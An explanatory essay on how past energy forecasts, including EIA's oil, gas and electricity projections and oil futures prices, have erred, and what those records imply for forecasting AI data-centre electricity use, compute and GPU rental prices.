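# What energy forecasting failures imply for projecting AI compute and electricity demand

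## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Energy forecasting means estimating the future prices, supply and use of fuels and electricity. Governments, utilities and traders have done it for half a century, and enough of their old forecasts survive to compare with what happened. In recent years forecasters have turned to the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, the chips inside them and the electricity they draw. These forecasts are too recent to have much of a track record, which is the main reason to look at the older ones.

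The forecasts matter because they are used to justify projects that take years to build. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that a developer who wants power from new power stations must plan three to five years ahead. AI policy depends on forecasts too. When legislators apply a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, they are implicitly forecasting how many models will exceed that threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10^26 operations came out in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, the group expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

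### Power, energy and the stock of chips

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours), because a year has 8,760 hours. Grid planners call the power that customers draw at a given moment the load, and the highest load in a period the peak load. Peak load determines how many power stations and lines a region needs, while annual energy determines how much fuel the stations burn.

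People often confuse annual energy use with power capacity. In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that American data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 (Berkeley Lab, 2025). Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024) gave "annual energy use" as 74 to 132 gigawatts, but gigawatts measure power, not energy. Dividing 325 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 37 GW, half of 74 GW, and 580 TWh gives 66 GW, half of 132 GW. The gigawatt figures are therefore evidently capacity, assuming that data centres use about half of their capacity on average.

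The laboratory's next edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), states that assumption explicitly, converting 649 TWh in 2030 into 148 GW of grid connections at 50% use. The average draw in that case is 74 GW. The same "74 gigawatts" therefore means 325 TWh a year if it is capacity at 50% use and about 649 TWh if it is average draw, so a reader who confuses the two is off by a factor of two before any forecasting error. Smith and colleagues add that the 50% figure is poorly documented. It reflects spare equipment and maintenance, and operators are trying to raise it. Energy use can also change while capacity stays the same. In one of their alternative cases, the servers that answer users' queries are used more heavily and draw more power when idle, which raises electricity use in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh with the same machines and grid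 connections.

Chip sales and chips in operation are likewise different quantities. An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI calculations, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). Market analysts count how many of them manufacturers ship each year; electricity use depends on the installed base, meaning all those running at the time. Smith and colleagues get from one to the other with simple bookkeeping:

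installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments − retirements

They assume every machine is retired after a fixed life, which is five years in their reference case (the central projection in a report that also gives alternatives). Suppose shipments double every year: 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 million. The installed base after five years is 31 million, and more than half of it was sold in the latest year. The fleet of cars turns over much more slowly. In most cases of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration, electric cars reach half of new sales by 2032, yet even with strict emission rules they are only 40 to 46% of the cars on the road in 2050. A mistaken sales forecast therefore takes decades to work through to fuel use for cars, but only a year or two to work through to electricity use for accelerators.

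### Two identities

Most forecasts of AI electricity, however elaborate, come down to one multiplication:

annual electricity = accelerators × server power per accelerator × utilisation × PUE × hours

Server power per accelerator includes each chip's share of the power drawn by the server's processors, memory and fans. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, uses the example of a common Nvidia server that draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW) and holds eight H100 chips rated at 0.7 kW each. That is nearly 1.3 kW per chip, so a forecaster who counted only the chips' ratings would miss about 45% of the server's power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. The excess over 1 goes mainly to cooling and to losses in distributing power. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American sites serving AI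 equipment in 2024.

Servers with one million accelerators, at 1.4 kW per accelerator, could draw at most 1.4 GW. At 70% utilisation, they would draw 0.98 GW on average. With a PUE of 1.2, cooling and losses would raise the average to 1.18 GW, or 10.3 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year.

Utilisation is the easiest term to misread because it has two meanings. In the calculation above, it means average power as a share of maximum power. Smith and colleagues use it to mean computing work as a share of the maximum, so they have to add the power that idle machines draw. A server at 20% computing utilisation that draws 20% of its rated power when idle and all of it when busy averages 36% of its rating (0.2 × 100% plus 0.8 × 20%). Using 36% instead of 70% in the example gives 5.3 TWh for the million accelerators. Someone who confused the two meanings and used 20% would get only 2.9 TWh.

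The second identity concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give it as one of two ways to estimate compute, the other being to count operations from the model's design:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × duration

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, using its developer's report of about 2,500 chip-days of training. Each chip could do 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

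Utilisation can also mean the arithmetic that a chip completes as a share of its theoretical peak. Epoch AI puts this share at 30 to 50% for large training runs, because chips lose time to memory bottlenecks and network delays. Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilisation for training servers, but their figure describes how busy the servers are. The two figures therefore do not conflict, but they are not interchangeable.

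A training run of 2,500 chip-days could use 2,500 chips for one day or 25 chips for a hundred days. Both use the same compute and roughly the same energy, but the load is a hundred times larger in the first case. Estimating the size of grid connection from a forecast of training compute therefore also requires a forecast of how long training runs will last.

Both identities are true by definition, so what forecasters have to estimate is the factors. Errors in the factors multiply, so a forecaster who overestimates each of four factors by 10% will overestimate the result by 46%.

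### Projections and forecasts

A forecast is what its author expects to happen, while a projection is what would happen if stated assumptions held. EIA stresses that its Annual Energy Outlook is a projection. The reference case keeps existing laws in place and lets tax credits expire on schedule. EIA (2016) wrote that this case was not intended as the most likely future and that the agency did not try to identify disruptive technologies. In the 2026 edition, EIA renamed the reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline".

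On this view, if Congress extends a tax credit and more wind farms are built than projected, the projection's condition was not met, which does not count as a failure of the calculation. EIA (2025) conceded that some readers may find it "unsatisfying" to hold policy fixed, but working out what a new law changes requires a fixed reference point. Holding policy fixed also biases projections in a predictable direction. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) acknowledges that assuming credits will expire, when legislators tend to renew them, lowers projections of renewable energy.

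In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984) recounts with some irony that official agencies did not distinguish sharply between the words until the mid-1940s, when an unexpected rise in birth rates embarrassed them. Demand for the numbers was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing, so they protected themselves from blame by calling the numbers projections. People kept using any figures with future dates. They had some reason to, since an agency would hardly publish numbers that nobody could use or choose assumptions it did not think reasonable. Keyfitz calls the arrangement a fiction that "served a valuable purpose".

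The campaign group Oil Change International (2016) complained that readers often take EIA's projections for forecasts, and the agency's 2026 outlook lists governments, industry and "other planners and decisionmakers" among its users. Those planning years ahead have little choice but to use the projections, because EIA's actual forecasts, published in its monthly Short-Term Energy Outlook, stop at the end of the next calendar year. If a utility orders a gas turbine based on a reference case that proves wrong, it loses the same amount whether the case is called a projection or a forecast. It therefore seems fair to score a projection as a forecast when judging whether to plan on it. Rerunning the model with the laws and prices that actually came about would be a better test of the model itself.

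Smith and colleagues' scenarios for data-centre electricity use all continue current trends and leave out technological breakthroughs, supply-chain changes and shortages of grid power. They are therefore projections, though the report also calls its central figure for 2028 a forecast.

### Error, bias and the no-change benchmark

The table shows four invented forecasts of a region's data-centre electricity use, in TWh. Each is one vintage, that is, one dated edition of a forecast that its author reissues every year. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, in per cent of the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. (The online textbook *Error measures* prefers this order too, but warns that many forecasters subtract the other way round.)

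| Year | Value a year earlier | Forecast | 80% interval | Outcome | Error | Error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 80–105 | 100 | −10% | −20% |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 130–170 | 125 | +20% | −20% |
| 3 | 125 | 120 | 105–140 | 160 | −25% | −22% |
| 4 | 160 | 210 | 180–240 | 200 | +5% | −20% |

The average absolute error ignores the signs, so errors of 10, 20, 25 and 5% average to 15%. Averaging the same errors with their signs gives −2.5%, which measures bias, the tendency to miss in one direction. This forecaster is often wrong but has almost no bias. Bias is more useful to find in an old record than scatter, because a user can correct for a consistent bias but can only allow for scatter.

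Whether a 15% error is good depends on how hard the quantity was to forecast. The usual benchmark is the no-change forecast, which takes the last known value as the prediction. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, divide a forecast's absolute error by that of the no-change forecast. A ratio below 1 means the forecast beat the benchmark. In their example, the forecast is 120, the last value is 105 and the outcome is 115, so the errors are 5 and 10 and the ratio is 0.5. In the table, the no-change forecast has an average absolute error of about 20%, so the invented forecaster also beat the benchmark.

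Beating the no-change forecast shows little skill when the quantity grows by a quarter every year, because the no-change forecast is then bound to be too low. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, calls for tests against "reasonable alternatives", and for a growing quantity the reasonable alternative is to assume that last year's growth rate continues. From year 2 on, that rule gives 125, 156 and 205 TWh, with an average absolute error below 2%, compared with 17% for the forecaster over the same three years. The growth in this invented example is unrealistically smooth, but a forecast of solar panels or AI chips can likewise beat the no-change forecast by a wide margin and still be less accurate than extrapolating the trend.

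Prediction intervals need their own score. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. Here two of four do, so coverage is 50% against a stated 80%. *Hour-Ahead Photovoltaic Power Prediction Combining BiLSTM and Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*, a study of solar forecasting, subtracts the stated share from the actual one, which would give −30 percentage points here. Four cases are far too few to show that the intervals are poorly calibrated. Many published ranges can't be tested this way because they have no stated probability. Smith and colleagues' range of 521 to 843 TWh for 2030 comes from setting every uncertain input to its highest or lowest value at once, and they describe it as a "stress test".

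### Why growing quantities need ratios

Percentage errors can be larger for high forecasts than for low ones, so averaging them favors forecasters who guess low. Armstrong and Collopy point out that a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 50% and a forecast of 200 has an error of 100%, though both are off by a factor of two.

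Percentage error penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. This hardly matters for slow-moving quantities, but it can badly distort scores over ten years of fast growth. Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 20% a year and actual growth is 40%. The quantity multiplies by 28.9 instead of 6.2, so the forecast is 79% too low. A second forecaster expects 40% and actual growth is 20%, so that forecast is 367% too high. Both forecasters missed the annual growth rate by 20 percentage points, and in both cases the larger of the forecast and the outcome is 4.7 times the smaller.

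Taking the logarithm of forecast over outcome makes the two errors exactly symmetric, at −1.54 and +1.54. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) recommends this measure because it is symmetric and has no units, so errors in watts, dollars and chips can be compared on one scale. Dividing the log error by the number of years gives the average error in the growth rate. The error can also be converted into time, which planners often want to know. In the first case, the quantity passed the level forecast for year ten about four and a half years early.

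Estimates of training compute already come with intervals. Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, each meant as a 90% interval. These intervals reflect uncertainty about existing models.

Ratios don't show the absolute size of an error. A factor of two is a nuisance when forecasting a small town's load, but on a national grid it amounts to dozens of power stations. Armstrong and Collopy similarly complain that percentages and relative errors have no obvious bearing on what a manager should do. Ratios are the right tool for comparing forecasters across decades and subjects, but judging the consequences of an error requires measuring it in gigawatts.

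## US government projections of oil and gas prices

EIA's Annual Energy Outlook is one of the fullest records on which to test these measures. Since 1996, the agency has compared past editions, starting with the one from 1982, with actual outcomes. Since 1994, it has produced the outlook with a computer model, the National Energy Modeling System, which calculates how much of each fuel Americans would produce, trade and use, and at what prices, under given assumptions.

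The two most important inputs are a projection of economic growth, which EIA buys from an outside company, and a path for the world oil price, which its own analysts draw up before anyone runs the model. The model can adjust both, but usually only slightly. The oil price in the outlook is therefore closer to an analyst's judgement than to a calculated result, and any error in it spreads to the other prices and quantities. EIA also publishes alternatives to the reference case, mostly in pairs, such as high and low oil prices or high and low oil and gas supply.

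### The scorecard

To score a past year, EIA takes the average absolute error of every earlier edition's projection for that year. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) gives these results for 1994 to 2021, with prices adjusted for inflation:

| Quantity | Average absolute error | Share of projections too high |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil price | 45.6% | 32.8% |
| Natural gas price (power stations) | 46.9% | 57.8% |
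| Coal price (power stations) | 20.5% | 42.2% |
| Electricity price | 9.8% | 31.6% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% |
| Natural gas production | 11.3% | 39.4% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 79.8% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81.3% |

The averages combine projections for the next year with projections for twenty years ahead, so they are hard to apply to a particular decision. EIA also reports the standard deviation of the errors (their typical spread around the average error) for each number of years ahead. For electricity sales, the spread is 1.6% one year after the base year, 4.6% after five years and 8.6% after ten. EIA uses logarithms for prices, so the spread is a ratio. For oil prices, it is a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.9 after five and 2.2 after ten. Oil price errors are more spread out after one year than electricity sales errors are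 after fifteen.

### Why prices miss by more than quantities

When demand for oil turns out higher than producers planned for, somebody has to use less or pump more, and in the short run neither is easy. Drivers still have to get to work in the cars they own, and a new oil field takes years to develop. The price therefore has to move a long way to bring supply and demand back together. Economists measure the response with elasticities, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Ignoring signs, and for small changes:

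price change = unexpected shift in demand ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

Suppose both elasticities are 0.1 and demand is 2% stronger than expected. The price will then be 10% higher than expected and the quantity sold only 1% higher, so the error in the price is ten times as large as the error in the quantity.

The oil market has been at least that volatile. According to *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986), the exporters' cartel OPEC raised its output by about 4 million barrels a day between August 1985 and mid-1986, in a world market of roughly 60 million. The price fell by more than half in the first half of 1986.

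Quantities are steadier than prices because, according to EIA, appliances, cars and industrial machinery are expensive and last for years, so people replace them slowly. Electricity prices are a partial exception among prices, with an average projection error of only 9.8%. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, which covers editions up to 2006, suggests one reason. Under traditional regulation, electricity prices follow a utility's average costs, and fuel made up only 40 to 50% of those costs, so a swing in fuel prices changes electricity prices by a smaller percentage.

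Data-centre electricity use is a quantity rather than a price, but older equipment does little to keep the total steady, because most of the installed accelerators are recent. Forecasts of data-centre load will probably have much larger errors than the 7.4% for national electricity sales.

An error of 7.4% is also larger than it looks. Americans bought about 3,800 TWh of electricity in 2021, so an error of that size would be about 280 TWh, or 32 GW of average load. Berkeley Lab's low estimate for all American data centres in 2028 is only slightly larger, at 325 TWh. Utilities build new plants mainly to serve growth, and the error is much larger as a share of growth. If a utility expects sales to rise from 100 to 115 over ten years and they reach 107, its forecast is 7.5% too high, but it has planned for more than twice the growth it got. Customers or shareholders then pay for plants that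 stand partly idle.

EIA overestimated electricity sales in 70.5% of its projections, and planners who all rely on projections that are too high will overbuild together. In its March 2026 retrospective, EIA explains that energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s while its projections kept rising. It attributes the gap to later efficiency laws and standards, weak growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and a shift towards industries that use less energy.

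The share of electricity sales projections that were too high has not always been near 70.5%. When EIA scored the editions from 1994 to 2006 against outcomes up to 2005, the share was only 26%, and the average error was 3.3%. EIA had projected too little demand for much of the 1990s. Then growth stopped, and dozens of projections from different editions turned out too high for that one reason, so they are closer to one large mistake than to dozens of independent ones.

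### The oil price that was supposed to keep rising

Expert opinion on oil changed several times in the decade before the price collapse. In March 1974, soon after OPEC's first big price increase, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that Arab producers could not hold crude at $10 a barrel for long even if they cut output to zero. By 1978 Gately had reviewed nearly two dozen models and analyses and expected no substantial change in inflation-adjusted prices over the next five years. Those prices doubled in 1979–80. After two surprise increases, most analysts expected prices to rise further.

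The most careful statement of that view came from Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, which compared ten prominent models of the world oil market in 1980–81. The organisers gave every modelling team the same assumptions about economic growth, oil resources and the cost of alternative fuels, and ran twelve scenarios. No model projected a lower real price in 2000 than in 1980 under any scenario. In a typical scenario, the projections for 2000 ranged from $40 to $80 a barrel in 1981 dollars. The forum's report concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, "not whether real prices will rise".

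The actual price in 2000 was $27.70, and lower still after adjusting for two decades of inflation. The models' projections were already wrong by 1985. The real price fell by nearly 40% between 1981 and 1985, before the collapse. Only three of the ten models projected any decline over that period, and each projected less than half the actual fall.

Gately traces much of the failure to how the models treated OPEC. In all ten, OPEC supplied whatever was left after subtracting other countries' production from world demand. Such a remainder is very sensitive to errors in the two larger numbers. World demand fell by 5 to 7 million barrels a day between 1980 and 1985, and other producers raised their output by about as much, so demand for OPEC's oil fell by 12 million. Just one model came close to that figure. (The same arithmetic explains the strangest number in EIA's scorecard, an average error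 of 487.5% for net petroleum imports. Imports minus exports were close to zero by the end of the period, so even a modest error in barrels became an enormous percentage.)

Demand fell partly as a delayed response to the price increase of 1973–74. People bought more efficient cars and boilers only as their old ones wore out, so much of the adjustment had still not happened by 1980. Because equipment changes slowly, next year's consumption is easy to forecast, but a large response to prices can take a decade to appear. The modellers had too little experience of high prices to estimate how large this response would be.

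By 1985, Saudi Arabia had cut its oil output by more than 60% from its 1979 level to support the price. It and some of its neighbours then decided to stop supporting the price and win back market share. A model in which OPEC always fills the gap between world demand and other producers' supply cannot represent that decision.

Huntington (1994), in *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s*, separated the sources of error in forecasts made in 1980. Up to 1986, most of the gap between projected and actual prices came from assumptions about economic growth and non-OPEC supply. After 1986, errors in how the models represented consumers' response to prices became a particular problem. Gately puts more weight on demand in the early years, but both accounts attribute the surprise to a combination of errors in the same direction. The agreement among ten models was weak evidence because they used the same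 main inputs and represented OPEC in the same way.

EIA's projections followed the same pattern. The table shows some of the agency's largest misses, using EIA figures. The first two rows are in nominal dollars, the third is in 1998 dollars and the last is in 2010 dollars.

| Edition | Year projected | Projected price per barrel | Actual price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1990 | $59 | $22 | +171% |
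| 1986 | 1998 | $54 | $12 | +351% |
| 2000 | 2008 | $21 | $74 | −72% |
| 2012 | 2016 | $112 | $35 | +217% |

EIA had seen prices collapse by the time of its 1986 edition, and its figure for 1986 was only 4% too high. But the agency corrected the starting point and kept the steep upward slope, so its projections again rose above actual prices. By 2000 it was projecting nearly flat prices, just before they soared. The 2012 edition projected that prices would stay at about $100, but they collapsed three years later. In each case the analysts seem to have relied too heavily on either the recent level of prices or their recent direction.

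Some of these projections were eventually close to right. The 1991 edition was 166% too high for 1998 but only 13% too high for 2005. In 1986, Gately predicted that oil prices would rise substantially over the next two decades. They rose from $14 to $59, but in 1998 they were only $12. An oil company that invested based on his prediction might have failed before prices rose.

An improving forecasting record can also be misleading. In the review up to 2006, EIA noted that its price projections had become much more accurate. Oil price errors averaged 52.9% over all editions since 1982 but only 20.8% for those since 1994. Part of the difference was that the newer editions' long-range projections could not yet be checked. By 2021 the average for editions since 1994 had risen to 45.6%.

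### The shale boom

Shale is a dense rock that holds oil and gas too tightly for ordinary wells, so drillers bore sideways through it and fracture it with high-pressure fluid. According to EIA, from about 2008 American producers drilled longer horizontal wells, fractured the rock more effectively and recovered more of the gas, which cut costs and raised output beyond what the agency had assumed.

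EIA's High Oil and Gas Supply case assumes larger resources and faster technical progress than the reference case, but in some years actual gas production exceeded even this case's projection. Oil outcomes generally fell between the high and low supply cases, though EIA concedes that even its more optimistic projections underestimated how fast production would grow and net imports would fall. Every reference case from the 1998 edition to the 2018 edition projected that the United States would still be a net importer of petroleum in 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019.

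Cheap gas also displaced coal in power stations, and environmental rules later hastened the closure of coal plants. Since the 2007 edition, 97.8% of EIA's projections of coal-fired generation were too high, by an average of nearly half. The average error was 11.3% for gas production, but 46.9% for the gas price and 36.0% for coal consumption. A forecaster who understood the coal industry perfectly could still have misjudged coal demand by missing what was happening in gas drilling.

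EIA had described this kind of mistake before the boom began. Its review up to 2006 says that early editions assumed much slower technical progress than occurred and missed advances that made oil and gas cheaper to produce. Knowing about the bias did not protect the agency from repeating it on a larger scale. (Its projections of wind and solar power were usually too low as well.)

But correcting a forecast by assuming faster progress can cause the opposite error. Output per worker in American coal mines rose by an average of 6.4% a year from 1985 to 2000. Models from before 1994 did not explicitly represent this growth and generally projected coal prices that were too high. EIA then built mining productivity into its new model, but productivity abruptly stopped rising around 2000. Most editions missed the change, and the agency began to project coal prices that were too low.

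### Prediction intervals built from past errors

If even the optimistic case can be too cautious, the spread between EIA's cases is a poor measure of uncertainty. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, proposed measuring it from the agency's own mistakes. They took 18 quantities from the outlooks of 1982 to 2016 and proceeded as follows:

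1. They calculated the error of each past reference-case projection. For prices they used the logarithm of forecast over outcome, because percentage errors in prices are lopsided.
2. They grouped the errors by horizon, the number of years between the base year and the year projected. The groups are small, with 31 errors at the shortest horizons and 19 at twelve years.
3. They turned each group into a probability distribution.
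4. They placed that distribution around the new projection, so that the interval widens with the horizon as past errors did.

For the third step they compared four methods. The first uses the past errors unchanged, including any bias. The second shifts them so that the median error is zero, which leaves EIA's projection at the centre. The third replaces them with a normal distribution centred on zero with the same spread. The fourth also uses a normal distribution, but takes its spread from how much the quantity has changed over past periods as long as the forecast. Only the fourth would suit a new field such as AI electricity demand, because it needs no record of old forecasts.

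EIA's 2022 retrospective follows this method and gives a standard deviation of 0.617 for the logarithm of oil price errors after five years. In a bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, which here is 0.79 in logarithms, or a factor of 2.2 in price. A projection of $70 a barrel therefore has an 80% interval of $32 to $154. Electricity sales have a five-year standard deviation of 4.6%, so a projection of 4,000 TWh has an 80% interval of about 3,780 to 4,250 TWh.

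Kaack and colleagues tested the methods on the 2003 to 2014 editions, building the first intervals from data up to 2002. A distribution scored better for being narrow and worse for putting probability far from the outcome. The bell curve based on past errors ranked first for 9 of the 18 quantities and first or second for 14. It also beat EIA's scenarios for nearly every quantity. On average, the range between EIA's highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the outcomes. EIA does not claim that this range has any particular probability of containing the outcome, but a planner who treated it as a realistic best and worst case would usually have seen the outcome fall outside it.

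Correcting for past bias mostly made the projections worse. It helped for coal production and household energy use, but for most quantities the direction of EIA's errors had changed, as it did for electricity sales. The no-change forecast beat EIA's reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues note that this result makes the no-change forecast look better than it should, because several long trends happened to level off in those years.

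*Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied the same four methods to EIA's monthly short-term forecasts from 2004 to 2024. The methods that use actual past errors generally did better than the bell curves, which systematically understated the chance of extreme price spikes. Prices occasionally jump and rarely fall as suddenly, and a symmetrical curve doesn't capture that difference.

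The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Agovic's twenty years of monthly forecasts covered several price spikes, while Kaack and colleagues had at most 31 errors at each horizon. With so few errors, a smooth curve is a reasonable way to fill the gaps, and unlike a list of past errors, it allows for errors larger than any seen so far. But Kaack and colleagues warned that a bell curve might underestimate extreme events. For a power plant that must buy gas during a cold spell, a price spike may matter more than all the ordinary months combined.

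A more basic objection is that past errors may not resemble future ones. EIA keeps revising its model, and technology, markets and laws change, so errors from the 1980s may be a poor guide to errors in the 2030s. Kaack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their results will hold for future data. However, they tested the intervals on later years that the method had not seen, and the intervals still did better than the scenarios, even though those years included the financial crisis and the shale boom.

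The reply is a good argument for preferring these intervals to EIA's scenarios, but beating a range that contains 14% of outcomes doesn't show that an 80% interval will contain 80%. An interval for electricity sales based on EIA's record up to 2006, when errors averaged 3.3%, would probably have been too narrow for later years. *The Applicability of Empirical Prediction Intervals to Energy Forecasting*, a conference abstract by Kaack, Apt and colleagues, suggests that the findings could carry over to other fields with similarly scarce data. But in a field where growth has recently sped up, past changes are smaller than the ones to come, so an interval based on them will be too narrow.

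## Oil futures and markets for computing power

In a futures contract, a buyer and a seller agree today on the price of something at a later date. That price reflects more than the price that traders expect, so it is not a pure forecast. Futures prices still seem a natural alternative to government analysts' projections, because oil traders lose money when they misjudge the market. Several exchanges now want to list futures on the rent of AI chips, and some supporters hope the prices will show where demand for computing power is heading.

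### Interest, storage and risk

Suppose the spot price of oil, the price for immediate delivery, is $70 a barrel. A trader can borrow $70 at 5% interest, buy a barrel and pay $4 to store it for a year, for a total cost of $77.50. If the futures price for delivery in a year were $80, the trader could buy the barrel now, sell a futures contract and lock in a profit of $2.50 without predicting oil prices. Other traders would do the same, raising the spot price or lowering the futures price until the profit disappeared.

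The futures price can stay below $77.50, however. An owner of oil could then sell it today and buy it back more cheaply through a futures contract, but a refinery that emptied its tanks this way would risk having to shut down if a delivery came late. Economists call the benefit of having stocks at hand the convenience yield. It is large when oil is scarce and small when tanks are full. This gives:

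futures price = spot price + interest + storage cost − convenience yield

With a convenience yield of $9, the futures price is $68.50. The calculation uses nobody's forecast, except that expectations already affect today's spot price. Expectations enter directly through another equation:

futures price = expected price + risk premium

Suppose everyone expects the oil price to be $72 in a year. A producer with debts to repay may still prefer a certain $68.50 to an uncertain $72. A speculator who buys at $68.50 earns $3.50 on average for taking the risk, so the risk premium in the futures price is −$3.50. The premium can also be positive, for instance when airlines are more eager to fix their fuel costs than producers are to fix their income.

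Both equations give $68.50. Someone who read that price as a forecast would conclude that traders expect oil to fall by $1.50, but everyone in the example expects it to rise by $2.

### How well oil futures have predicted oil prices

Oil prices have no steady trend, and the no-change forecast has proved hard to beat. In *What do we learn from the price of crude oil futures?*, Alquist and Kilian (2010) found that futures prices tended to be less accurate than the no-change forecast, as measured by mean squared error. This measure squares each miss before averaging, so a $20 miss counts four times as much as a $10 miss.

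The test covered January 1991 to February 2007, with forecasts from one to twelve months ahead. Alquist and Kilian found that the no-change forecast, which assumes the price will stay at today's level, also tended to beat other statistical models and was much more accurate than surveys of professional forecasters.

They attributed the poor performance of futures as forecasts to large variations in the gap between futures and spot prices, which they explained by the convenience yield. When refiners worry about a shortage, they buy oil to fill their tanks, which raises the spot price relative to the futures price. Someone who reads the futures price as a forecast will then predict a fall in prices, although only the amount refiners will pay for the security of having oil in storage has changed.

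A forecast can also be unbiased without being accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, Kilian and Alquist showed that theory gives some reason, under certain conditions, to expect futures prices to be unbiased, but none to expect them to predict well by mean squared error. In their data, futures-based forecasts were also biased.

The 1991–2007 result probably understated the accuracy of futures in one respect. Most such tests use forecasts of the average price over a month. If oil climbs steadily from $60 to $70 during March, the March average is $65, but the price on the last day is $70. Futures prices from the end of the month reflect the full rise, while a no-change forecast based on the monthly average does not. At short horizons, forecasts based on end-of-month futures prices have a squared error about 40% lower than the usual no-change forecast. Much of this gain may come from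 using more recent prices rather than from using futures, because a no-change forecast could also start from the last day's price. Futures for more distant months have also predicted oil prices better since the mid-2000s than they did before.

Another remedy is to estimate the risk premium and remove it. In the example above, adding $3.50 to the futures price would recover the expected $72. But economists have many ways of estimating the premium, and their estimates differ. Baumeister and Kilian (2016) chose among the estimates by how accurately the adjusted futures prices had predicted the spot price. The resulting measure of expectations was substantially more accurate than the alternatives. The method needs a long history of futures prices and outcomes, so nobody could apply it to a market in its first years.

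These corrections don't help when traders are slow to see a change coming. Oil futures prices seem to have adjusted only gradually to China's growth in the 2000s, and later to the financial crisis and the shale boom. EIA's long-run projections missed some of the same changes, so having money at stake did not necessarily make traders better forecasters than EIA's analysts.

Wars pose a different problem, because a futures price averages over outcomes that are far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is the months before a war in an oil-exporting region, such as the one that began in Iran on 28 February 2026. Traders see a 10% chance of war, which would raise oil to $130, and otherwise expect $65. The expected price is $71.50, and the futures price is the same if there is no risk premium. That price will be 10% too high if there is no war and 45% too low if there is. A government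 forecaster who publishes the most likely price will choose $65, which is exactly right in nine cases out of ten and 50% too low in the tenth. Neither the traders nor the forecaster has made a mistake, and a single price shock can't show which method is better. A planner who saw only one of these prices would not know that oil might reach $130.

### What it costs to rent a GPU

AI developers who do not own enough accelerators rent them at hourly rates. The best price record is for Nvidia's H100, which predates the faster B200. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The research firm attributes the increase to a surge in demand, including from AI companies that had just raised money. Rentals without a long contract were sold out for every type of GPU.

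A no-change forecast of the H100's rent made in October would have been 28% too low after five months. That exaggerates how badly a typical forecast would have done, because October was the low point. The usual reason to expect rents to fall is that newer chips make older ones less attractive. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) builds this into its pricing formulas by treating compute as a good that becomes obsolete on a known schedule. But the H100's rent rose by more than a third when the newer B200 was already available. Even if chips become obsolete on a known schedule, their rents until then also depend on how scarce chips are.

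The price of renting an H100 is also hard to define. In mid-2026 Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, put reserved H100s at the largest cloud companies in the mid-$7 range per hour, while smaller specialised clouds charged little more than $2 for short-term use. The reserved price had held steady, while the short-term price of a B200 had risen sharply in the spring and then fallen back. An analyst could therefore choose a price series to support the claim that compute is getting scarcer, getting cheaper or staying the same.

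Part of the gap reflects differences in what customers get, such as networking between chips, reliability and support. But the uncertainty carries over to any estimate based on rents. Bandi (2026), in *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, calculated that the AI chips installed at the end of 2025 provided computing services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, a threefold range even though the chips already existed.

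### The plans for compute futures

CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced in August 2026 that it would list two contracts on 5 October, one on the rent of H100s and the other on the rent of B200s. The contracts would follow price indices from Silicon Data, a start-up that collects data on GPU rents (CME Group, 2026). According to the exchange's product page, *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and buyers can choose any month up to three years ahead. The two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering computing time. If a cloud company sells a contract at $2.40 an hour and the index ends at $2.00, it receives $292, which makes up for the lower rent on one of its chips.

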